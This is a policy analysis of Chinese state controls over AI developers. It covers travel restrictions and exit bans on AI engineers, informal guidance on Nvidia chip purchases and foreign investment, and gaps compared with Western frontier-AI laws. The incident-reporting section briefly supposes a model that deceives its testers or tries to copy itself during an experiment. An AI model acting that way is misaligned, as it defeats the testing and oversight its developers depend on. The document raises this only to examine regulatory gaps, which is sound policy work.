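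Both founders were based in Singapore, so the ban worked only because they came to the meeting. A founder who has moved abroad can refuse such a summons, but may then be unable to visit China safely and could expect a worse outcome for the company. The order to undo the sale came a month after the newspaper's report, and by then Xiao and Ji had a strong personal reason to cooperate, whatever they thought of the decision.

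Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian neither confirmed nor denied the bans, telling Agence France-Presse on 26 March that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). His answer is weak evidence against the report because the NDRC, not the foreign ministry, was conducting the review. The bans would also fit normal practice, since Beijing routinely stops people who may face investigation from leaving the country, according to Fortune (2026). Officials have not said publicly whether or when the bans ended.

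### Approval for trips abroad

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring certain people in advanced AI work to get approval before traveling abroad. Its unnamed sources said that officials had notified founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), officials were choosing people for their importance to the country rather than just their seniority or employer. It was unclear how many people were on the list or which roles officials might add.

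China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Fortune points out that the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private business were new. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to some relatives. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips, according to *La Chine a étendu les restrictions de voyage à l'étranger*, a French account of the story. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, two sources said that agencies had already told several people about the rule for their families. Officials planned to add more people over time. The Taiwanese site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, reported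 that the measures were not a complete ban on travel by these people or their relatives, and that it was unclear whether they applied to the families of everyone on the list.

The Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg have each reported travel limits from their own sources. This is good evidence that officials have been tightening control over the movements of some private-sector AI staff. The evidence for the approval requirement comes mainly from Bloomberg's two reports. No official notice, application form or list of names has become public, so it is not known how many people are affected or what share of requests officials refuse.

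### Four degrees of restriction

English-language headlines often call all these measures travel bans or curbs, but they restrict travel to different degrees. An engineer who has only been advised against travel can still leave. An engineer whose employer holds their passport has no document to travel on. Someone on an approval list may have a passport but needs an official's consent to leave, and border officers will turn back anyone under an exit ban.

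| Restriction | Reported example | Possible legal basis | How the person could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Warnings about the United States, early 2025 | None stated, and advice alone needs none | Ignore it, at the risk of displeasing officials |
| Passport held by the employer | DeepSeek, March 2025 | The employee's consent or a company rule | Ask for it back; complain to the police or bring an employment claim |
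| Prior approval | Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, 2026 | State secrets law, if the person holds a classified post; no basis stated | Appeal within the employer or to the agency, with no clear procedure |
| Exit ban | Manus's founders, March 2026 | Exit and Entry Administration Law; since September 2026, also Order 841 | Administrative review or a lawsuit |

A person can move quickly from one row of the table to another. If an engineer ignores travel advice, the company may ask for their passport, and an engineer who travels without approval may face an exit ban after returning. None of the news reports describes such a case, but the possibility gives people a reason to follow even polite advice.

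### Exit bans under the 2013 law

The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, provides the main legal basis for exit bans. Article 12 bars Chinese citizens from leaving if they are criminal suspects or defendants, have not finished serving a sentence, or have an unfinished civil case in which a court has forbidden them to leave. Its fifth ground also allows State Council departments to stop someone whose departure might endanger national security and interests. The article sets no maximum length for a ban on this ground and doesn't require the person to have broken any law.

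The fifth ground is the most likely basis for the bans on Xiao and Ji. The NDRC is a State Council department, and officials had given a regulatory review as their reason. There has been no report that either man was a criminal suspect. The foreign investment review measures do not empower officials to keep a deal's participants in the country. This is an inference from the available powers, because officials have not publicly named the law they used.

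The same ground could support an approval system. A ministry could formally bar each listed engineer from leaving, then suspend the ban whenever it approved a trip. Border officers would enforce it like any other exit ban. Bloomberg's sources did not describe such a mechanism. Without one, an engineer who kept a passport might well get through the border without approval, so officials would have to rely on the employer, or on the engineer's fear of consequences afterwards, to prevent unapproved trips.

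### Passports held by a private employer

The Passport Law forbids any organisation or individual to withhold a passport unlawfully. It lets courts, prosecutors, police and state security bodies seize one when a case they are handling requires it, but gives no such power to hedge funds or AI companies. High-Flyer therefore probably needed its employees' consent to hold their passports. The published accounts don't show whether employees at DeepSeek consented freely or because refusing would have ended their careers at the company.

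Different rules apply to officials and managers of state companies, who commonly have to leave their passports with their organisation and need its approval for private trips. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, write that failing to get this approval or to hand back a passport is usually an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers can stop the person only if a competent authority has imposed a formal exit restriction and notified them. Another authority can still impose a ban even if the employer has approved the trip.

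According to Song and Guan, whether someone is a public official depends mainly on the person's actual position and public functions. These rules therefore don't cover a DeepSeek engineer merely because the work is important. An engineer on loan to a government project might qualify, as might a manager at a state-controlled company. Most staff at private developers would not, so a private company that copies a state enterprise's passport practice doesn't have the same legal basis for it.

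### When an engineer becomes a holder of state secrets

The clearest legal basis for requiring advance approval is the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature last revised in 2024. People who work in classified posts need official approval to leave China. The authorities must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Limits on travel and new jobs continue for a period after the person leaves the post.

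A state secret is information about national security or interests, which can include science and technology, that an authority has classified through a legal procedure and that only certain people may know for a set time. The travel restrictions depend on a person's post and the classified information that goes with it. Exceptional ability alone does not make someone a holder of state secrets. The law grades posts by how much secret material they involve.

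An AI engineer at a private company could still be subject to the travel limits on people who handle state secrets. The company might win a defence contract and assign the engineer to the classified part of it. An authority might classify a technology that the company is developing. The engineer might also have joined from a military laboratory and still be under the travel limits of the old post. Each case should involve a classification decision or a designated post, and the engineer would normally know about it through vetting, training and a confidentiality agreement.

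The Next Web reports a looser reason for the passport measures, which is possible access to information that "may be classified" as a state or commercial secret. Unclassified know-how about training a model is usually a commercial secret. A company can protect such secrets through contracts and lawsuits, but knowing one doesn't by itself oblige someone to seek the state's approval before a personal trip abroad. The weights and papers that a developer like DeepSeek has published aren't secret, but its failed experiments and unreleased methods might be.

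The approval list, as Bloomberg describes it, fits the state secrets system poorly. Bloomberg's sources said that officials choose individuals by how critical they are to the country, whereas the secrets law applies to people according to the posts they hold. Some people on the list may also hold classified posts. Officials have stated no legal basis for requiring the others to get approval, and the secrets law would provide one only if an authority had classified their work.

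### The State Council order of July 2026

The State Council published Order No. 841, its regulation on exit and entry administration, on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists the regulation's aims as standardising border administration, protecting travellers' rights, and safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests. Officials told the press that they mainly wanted to fill gaps concerning the safety of citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners, and companies that help people apply for travel documents. The provision on technology is one sentence in Article 4.

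Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in Sinocism's partial translation, lets MOFCOM and other State Council departments bar a citizen from leaving China if the person has violated rules on export control, technology import and export or similar matters, and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Lawyers at Han Kun Law Offices treat this as an addition to the grounds in Article 12 of the 2013 law. The ban has no fixed term, unlike two others in Article 4, which last from six months to three years.

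Lawyers and analysts differ over how far the new power extends. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export-control body, says Article 4 provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive. It reads the article as covering threats to national security in general as well as breaches of particular rules. Song and Guan read it more narrowly, saying that there must be a violation and that officials may not stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer.

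The narrower reading is closer to the text, at least for technology. It fits the Manus case poorly, because officials were asking about foreign investment rules, which Article 4 does not name. The words "or other regulations" might cover those rules, but officials would have little need to read Article 4 so broadly, because the 2013 law already lets them act on a possible danger to national security without proving a violation.

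How the new power affects frontier developers depends on what the export rules cover. Under the catalogue now in force, an engineer who sends a general language model's weights abroad has probably not broken a licensing rule. If the October draft became final, someone who sent a restricted model to a foreign customer without a licence could personally face an exit ban, which could deter an engineer far more than a fine on the company. Failing to complete the interim registration might also count as a violation, although late registration would rarely endanger China's technological security.

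Article 3 could affect many more travellers. Border and visa authorities may question applicants about their reasons for travelling and demand documents or electronic data. They can refuse to issue travel documents to anyone who gives false information, or stop that person from leaving. Suppose an engineer tells a border officer that a week in Singapore is a holiday, but messages on the engineer's phone show three job interviews. The false answer alone could be enough to stop the trip, even though looking for a job abroad is not an offence under the order.

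Press accounts differ on how broad the order is. Asia Times (2026) says it is meant to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how in industries subject to export controls, while Agence France-Presse called the restrictions "sweeping" in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The order's article on technology supports the regulator's claim, since it requires a violation, but it does not address the approval list, which officials had reportedly been using for months without citing the order.

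Cautious employers may add to the effect. Song and Guan advise technology companies to cover foreign trips in their export control procedures, with written records and clear limits on what each traveller may discuss. They list AI among the fields that need particular attention, and recommend a review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. A company that follows this advice would screen its employees' travel even without an official request.

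### Contesting a restriction

Article 6 of the order requires the authority that bans someone from leaving to give them written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress. Song and Guan present this as an addition to the 2013 law. The authority need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Border officers tell the traveller only what the deciding authority has instructed them to. An AI founder banned on national security grounds may therefore still first learn of the ban at passport control and be told little else about it.

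The usual remedies are administrative review and a lawsuit. When a State Council department has made the decision, the same department conducts the first review. A person who loses can then go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling. Manus's owners, by contrast, could not appeal the order to undo the sale. Challenging a travel restriction is still difficult without written reasons, and a founder who needs the same ministry's approval for a deal has good reason not to sue it.

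Informal restrictions are harder to contest because there may be no decision to challenge. An engineer who asks an agency for permission and hears nothing cannot easily prove a refusal. An engineer whose employer keeps their passport has a better legal argument, and the police could order the company to return it. But the employer would then be hostile, and the engineer would still not know before reaching the airport whether they were under an exit ban.

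Officials have reportedly imposed the requirement on relatives too, but have offered no public legal basis for doing so. Song and Guan note that Order 841 does not automatically extend restrictions on identity documents to the spouses and children of people in sensitive positions. A spouse who has never worked in AI has presumably broken no export rule and holds no state secrets. A ministry could try to rely on the national security ground in the 2013 law, but it would have to explain how a spouse's or child's travel endangers the country.

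### Whether the limits serve their aims

Travel limits can keep an engineer from describing an unpublished training method to a competitor in person abroad, but not on a video call, and they don't restrict what a company itself publishes. China's leading developers release detailed papers and, in many cases, model weights, so the remaining secrets are mostly data recipes, failed experiments and plans for the next model.

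Travel limits are easier to justify as a defence against poaching. A foreign company can make an offer by phone, but an engineer who can't leave China will find it hard to take a job in California. The limits can also slow moves like Manus's to Singapore. Officials grew more afraid of losing technology and talent after Manus was sold, although Bloomberg's sources said in May that the approval requirement was not necessarily a response to the sale.

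Meng's case showed that detention abroad is a real risk, but that risk justifies much less than officials have reportedly done. Advice to avoid the United States and countries likely to arrest people at its request would address most of it. Requiring approval for every foreign destination goes further than that, as does holding a passport that an engineer could use for a holiday in Thailand. The rule for families might reduce the chance that a foreign government puts pressure on a relative, but its more important effect is probably to make it harder for a household to emigrate one member at a time.

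Bloomberg's main objection is that the limits could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep talented people. They may also lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. This is a serious problem for a list based on importance, because graduate students who expect to become valuable are not yet on it and are freest to leave before they do any valuable work in China. The limits would then keep today's leading engineers in the country but lose part of the next generation.

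The travel limits could also discourage Chinese researchers who already work abroad from returning. A researcher in London who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to weigh the risk of losing the freedom to travel, and perhaps of a spouse losing it too. Taking foreign citizenship first would give some protection, since the technology provision in Order 841 applies only to Chinese citizens. But China does not recognise dual nationality, so the returner would need a visa or permit to live there, and CISTEC notes that the 2013 law also lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if other laws bar their exit.

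These harms are still predictions. None of the reports gives a number for engineers who resigned, turned down an offer or stayed abroad because of the limits. The Cryptonomist suggests watching for lower retention, slower publication and smaller delegations at international events, but offers no figures. Some companies might benefit from the limits, since staff who can't easily take foreign jobs have less bargaining power over pay.

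Conference attendance would be the easiest effect to measure, but a simple count could mislead because Chinese researchers also miss American conferences for other reasons, including visa refusals and travel costs. A better test would compare people at the companies Bloomberg named with those at other Chinese laboratories, using attendance at conferences outside the United States before and after spring 2026. If senior authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped attending meetings in Singapore while their junior colleagues and university researchers still came, the approval list would be a likely cause.

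No report describes officials refusing a trip to an AI safety meeting or granting an exemption for one. Developers can still meet foreign researchers online or host them in China. But officials are most likely to put on the list the engineers who know most about how a frontier model fails. If only policy staff can travel, foreign researchers will learn less about the tests a Chinese laboratory has run. Engineers who must report every foreign contact afterwards may also volunteer less, even about problems that both countries would benefit from understanding.

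## Unpublished instructions to AI companies

Chinese officials often tell private companies what to do without publishing a rule, as with the approval list for travelling engineers. They have also reportedly told AI developers not to buy certain Nvidia chips or accept money from certain investors, and screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek. A common Chinese term for such instructions is window guidance (窗口指导), which originally meant the central bank's informal directions to commercial banks about lending.

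### Five ways to direct a company

| Method | Who gives the instruction | Why a company obeys | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summoned talk | A ministry or regulator, in a meeting | It needs the same officials' approval for other things | Occasionally a public notice; usually only the participants' accounts |
| Guidance to a sector | A ministry, by letter, phone or meeting, to several companies at once | The same, and its competitors have heard the message too | Letters in company files; cancelled orders |
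| Request through a province | Provincial or city officials, for Beijing or on their own initiative | They influence its land, subsidies and local permits | Accounts from the people affected |
| Small state shareholding | A director whom the state shareholder appoints | It wants to keep its content licences | The company register shows the stake, but not what the director says |
| Party organisation | A higher Party committee, through the company's Party secretary | Managers who are members answer to Party discipline | Publicity about Party activities; minutes stay internal |

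A company that declines an informal request has usually broken no rule, so officials have no grounds to fine it, but they can delay its next application.

Some summoned talks have a legal basis. The Data Security Law lets regulators call in a company whose handling of data carries a serious risk and require it to fix the problem. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator announced that it had called in Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. At about that time, officials were also writing to Chinese buyers of the H20, but they did not announce those letters.

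Small state shareholdings are easier to see. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund under the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, which an ordinary investor with 1% would not get. ByteDance has said that it needed the investment to obtain a news licence for its Chinese apps. A similar state investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. Both subsidiaries distribute content, and the stakes give the state some influence over those businesses, but decisions about training a model or releasing its weights may never reach their boards.

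The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state company, the Party committee discusses major business decisions first. In a private company, the organisation has the narrower formal role of promoting Party policy, monitoring compliance with the law and organising staff. It could easily pass on an instruction, but the press reports on chips, investors and foreign capital all attribute the instructions to ministries, regulators or provincial officials. How much Party organisations influence frontier developers is therefore mostly guesswork.

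### Investors and recruiters around DeepSeek

The Information first reported on 14 March 2025, citing two people, that the Zhejiang government was screening DeepSeek's potential investors. The same article revealed the company's travel limits. In The Decoder's view, the screening was meant to prevent data leaks and unauthorised acquisitions.

The screening went much further than the foreign investment review, since Zhejiang officials reportedly vetted any potential investor, Chinese or foreign, before a first conversation. No published rule gives a province this power. It is not known whether officials turned anyone away or how long the screening lasted.

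Zhejiang officials reportedly also told recruiters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone. The evidence is thinner here, since no recruiter is known to have confirmed the request publicly and its text has not appeared. If officials did make the request, it did not solve the problem. By June 2026 DeepSeek had lost key researchers, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was telling prospective investors that they must promise not to poach its staff, according to Ground News' *‘No poaching’ our people, China's AI behemoth DeepSeek reportedly tells investors*, which summarises a CNBC report. Such a promise is a private deal term that DeepSeek could write into a contract and enforce, unlike an official's phone call to a recruiter.

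### Guidance on Nvidia chips

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were urging companies to choose Chinese processors over the H20. The pressure increased after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in the summer of 2025. On 12 August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices that authorities had sent to various companies over the previous few weeks. The strongest warnings concerned government and national security work.

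The letters did not ban the H20, according to the longer text of the story in Advisor Perspectives (2025), which draws on more than half a dozen people. In some of them, officials asked why the company bought H20s rather than local chips, whether it had to, and whether it had found any security problems. A company that has to justify a purchase to its regulator in writing can infer that the regulator disapproves. Officials feared that Nvidia's chips could report their location or be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denies, and they also wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to create a market just large enough for Huawei's supply, while letting companies buy H20s for the rest of their needs.

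A month later the internet regulator gave a much blunter instruction. It told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, the Financial Times reported on 17 September 2025, citing three people. The newspaper first said the order covered all Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to the correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Without a published text to check, even reporters with good sources can get the scope of an instruction wrong. Later that day Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) confirmed the narrower version from its own sources.

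The H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, caused officials more difficulty. By 8 January 2026 they had reportedly asked companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, Fortune). The following week, just as Washington formally approved exports of the chip, Chinese officials called companies to meetings and told them not to buy it unless necessary. Customs authorities told their agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. In The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story, one person called the wording so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was permanent.

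### How the H200 instruction changed

About two weeks later, officials changed their minds. Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. DeepSeek also received approval, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*. But officials had not settled the conditions. They had discussed requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each purchase. A fifth source said the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing orders.

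The approvals had little effect for months. By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none because buyers were holding back after Beijing's request to pause, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. On 8 July The Information reported a new plan by Beijing to allow fewer than 200,000 chips. Companies could use them only to train models, and only on public data, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). A week later Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). His testimony is useful because he is a named official with access to export records, but it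 doesn't show how much of the effect came from Beijing's guidance and how much from American licence terms.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips began in August. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* says the NDRC was deciding on server orders case by case. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them in Hong Kong, where neither had a data centre, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. By mid-November an estimated 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its estimate is similar to the half a million chips Nvidia was thought to be holding for China in August.

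In less than a year, the official position went from a near-ban to conditional approval, then to a smaller quota, and then to a larger allowance that companies mostly had to keep outside the mainland. Officials did not have to amend a published rule to make any of these changes.

### American money in AI start-ups

Bloomberg was also first to report limits on American capital, on 24 April 2026, three days before the order to undo the Manus sale. According to its article *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*, the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies in the preceding weeks to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One source said Moonshot had received this guidance, and another named StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large language models. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance should not let shareholders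 sell shares to American investors without approval.

This guidance covers more than the foreign investment review does. For most technology companies, the review requires a filing only if the foreign investor gains control. An American pension fund buying 0.5% of ByteDance from a former employee would fall far short of control.

The NDRC denied the report at a press conference on 22 May. People's Daily's *China never barred tech firms from accepting foreign investment* (2026) reports spokesperson Li Chao as saying that China had never required its technology companies to reject foreign investment, but that such investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm national security. The denial and the report can both be accurate, because Li denied that companies had to refuse foreign money, while Bloomberg reported that they needed approval before taking American money. A spokesperson could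 not have sidestepped a published rule this way, because reporters would have had the text.

It is hard to tell whether the companies complied. StepFun was closing its foreign entities and moving its capital into China, but Bloomberg attributes this to a separate campaign against Chinese businesses with offshore parents. Nobody has named an American investor that lost a deal because of the guidance. The US Treasury's own restrictions had already discouraged many American funds from investing in Chinese AI, so their absence from a funding round is weak evidence that the companies complied. Moonshot does have a clear reason to obey, because it was considering a stock market listing and would need Chinese regulators to cooperate.

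### Where obedience runs out

Companies seem to follow these instructions most closely when officials can check the result. Customs officers can hold a shipment of chips, so ByteDance could not quietly ignore the January instruction on H200s. Chips that enter China unofficially are harder to check. The Information reported on 10 December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. Beijing's known instructions concerned other Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek may not have defied any of them directly, but it was not following the general advice to choose Chinese hardware. By May 2026, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, companies such as DeepSeek were increasingly emphasising their reliance on local chips. It is easier for a company to satisfy officials with such statements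 than by giving up better hardware.

DeepSeek may have been even less cooperative in February 2025. It was absent when Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, held a technology policy meeting with local companies including Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), Trivium China thought it more likely that the company had declined than that officials had failed to invite it. This is a guess, and declining an invitation would not have meant disobeying an order. But a few days later, Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in Beijing.

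Chip guidance has not reduced demand for Nvidia's products, and this is its clearest limit. In September 2026, a year after the internet regulator made companies cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, the industry ministry asked them how many of a newer workstation chip, the RTX PRO 5500, they planned to buy. It told some that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million, worth over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceeded six million, about twice what Nvidia expected to make for the whole world in 2027. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so the figures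 probably exaggerate demand. Even so, companies that had come to prefer Chinese chips would not have ordered this many.

Although officials can stop a purchase of Nvidia chips with a meeting, they can't make Huawei's factories produce more chips. As long as Chinese chips are scarce or worse for training, each instruction not to buy Nvidia's slows the developers that Beijing wants to succeed. This conflict explains the H200 reversal better than company defiance does, since there are no reports that the companies refused to obey. Bargaining with Washington may also have played a part.

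### Speed and deniability, and what they cost

Officials told companies not to buy the H200 in the same week that Washington cleared it for export. Drafting and publishing an import ban would have taken longer, and withdrawing it a fortnight later would have been embarrassing. A published ban would also have been easy to challenge at the World Trade Organization. Informal pressure isn't necessarily exempt from trade law, since in 1988 a panel under the WTO's predecessor treated Japan's guidance to its own chipmakers as an export restriction. But a foreign government has a much weaker case if its only evidence is what unnamed people told a newspaper.

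Leaving instructions unpublished gives officials only limited secrecy. The press learned of the September 2025 and January 2026 chip instructions within days, and news of the August 2025 letters sent shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon up by their daily limit of 20%. But officials can still deny an instruction, or say later that companies misunderstood it.

The changing instructions hurt the companies most, because a developer planning a training run needs to know months ahead how many chips it will have. Companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, but in 2026 the number they could expect depended on meetings whose conclusions kept changing. The price of the few chips on the mainland suggests how scarce they were. EconoTimes found a university procurement result from 21 October that listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each, more than twice the roughly $27,000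 at which Chinese companies had ordered them from Nvidia. One small purchase is weak evidence of the general price, and a reseller's margin and taxes may account for some of the difference.

Officials also treat companies unevenly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the first to receive approval for H200s, while other companies joined a queue without knowing the criteria for approval. A start-up in that queue has no rule to cite if it thinks officials treated it unfairly. If Moonshot turned down an American investor after a phone call from the NDRC, its shareholders would have no document to show them why the company had accepted a lower price from someone else.

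Vague instructions can also lead companies to do more than officials asked. The August 2025 letters were strictest about sensitive government work, but Reuters later reported that Beijing had in effect blocked H20 sales from around that month. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. Officials may have hardened their position in private, or cautious buyers may have applied advice about some uses to all of them. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the ministries may not be able to either, since a company that stops buying out of caution has no reason to report that it misread the letter.

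## How far these controls replace regulation of frontier developers

Chinese officials can halt a chip order with a meeting and undo a company sale with one sentence, but laws on frontier developers do more than let officials block deals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and secure them. The table compares seven functions of such laws with the nearest Chinese controls.

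| Function | California and the EU | Nearest Chinese control | Does China do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify frontier developers | Compute thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in California, 10²⁵ in the EU | Export registration; filings for public services | Partly, by accident |
| Test models before release | California: published risk assessments; EU: evaluation, including adversarial tests | Security assessment of public services | Mainly for content |
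| Secure weights | Both require security measures | General cybersecurity duties; export penalties | Partly |
| Require incident reports | California: within 15 days; EU: without undue delay | Cybersecurity incident reports | Only for attacks, breakdowns and leaks |
| Oversee internal use | California: risk summaries sent to the state; EU: mostly tied to models meant for the market | None | No |
| Stop a dangerous release | California: no such power; EU: the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Licence refusal, temporary ban, informal request | Yes, if officials know of the danger |
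| Give the public an account | California: published frameworks and model reports; EU: summaries of training data | None | No |

### What the controls do and leave undone

The interim export registration comes closest to a list of frontier developers, because the October draft selects models by compute, size and ranking. But a developer that keeps its model in China, or sells foreigners only API access, has nothing to register. The internet regulator will know about that developer if it serves the mainland public. A laboratory that trains a huge model only for its own research could stay off both lists.

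The draft's compute threshold is the same as California's and is poorly suited to identifying frontier developers in China. Training a large sparse model may take only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the EU to presume a systemic risk but a seventh of California's threshold.

China requires a test before some releases. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats the security assessment for public AI services as a foundation for emergency preparedness. To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A model could meet all these requirements and still help someone design a pathogen.

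The trade publication Compliance Week argues that regulators could fill this gap by adding new standards to the existing filing, without a new legal theory. Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, control changes more tightly after retraining, and accept conditions on access. This is practical for hosted services, but it would not cover a developer that only publishes weights unless regulators also broadened the definition of a service.

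China already has organisations that can test AI models for safety. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported state-led work on a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. No published rule requires a model to score well on either benchmark before release.

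Chinese controls protect model weights mainly by punishing people who send them abroad. The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to protect their networks, but it sets no particular standard for weights, even those that might be worth billions. Officials discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises Reuters. The October draft contains no such offence. If a developer publishes its weights, securing them matters only before release.

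Incident reporting has a similar gap. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes how regulators have clarified the reporting duties for infrastructure in China. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules cover attacks, breakdowns and data leaks, so a company may not have to report that a model deceived its testers or tried to copy itself during an experiment. A Chinese standards body has also issued guidelines on AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

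This gap now also hinders diplomacy. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a channel for telling each other about incidents involving advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. Beijing can pass on only what it knows, so it cannot use the channel to report failures that companies have not disclosed.

Models that a company uses only internally are almost free of Chinese oversight. The generative AI measures exclude them, and export rules don't apply until technology leaves the country. When officials rationed Nvidia's H200 chips, they reportedly attached conditions to internal work, allowing companies to train only on public data. That shows they can influence a training run when a developer needs something from them, but the condition didn't address what the resulting model might do. A developer could use its strongest model for months to write code and run experiments before any regulator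 learned what it could do.

China is much better equipped to stop a model's release than to judge whether the model is dangerous. MOFCOM can refuse an ordinary export licence or, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban the export of an unlisted technology. Officials can also call the company and ask it not to release the model. Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that the October draft shows Beijing making clear that it can shut off the outflow of open models, without doing so now. No official is publicly known to have blocked a model because it was dangerous, and an official without test results would have to guess which model to block.

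Chinese developers also don't have to tell the public about the risks. MiniMax disclosed its export registration to investors in a stock exchange filing, but a private company such as DeepSeek can choose what to publish. Outsiders are left to rely on rumor and estimates. In the online discussion of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, one participant relayed an anonymous claim that DeepSeek secretly tested its models for dangerous capabilities, then put the chance that it ran tests of the best available standard at less than one in five. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is a considerable improvement on this, though the company can change it at any time.

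A statute doesn't guarantee good practice either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the American company xAI, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek, which published that policy months later. Mistral came last, even though it is subject to the EU AI Act.

### Formal rules and company promises

China has no national AI law. The closest equivalent for frontier risk is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature added in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Bird & Bird's *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law* summarizes the article as affirming state support for research on AI theory and algorithms, advancing ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision.

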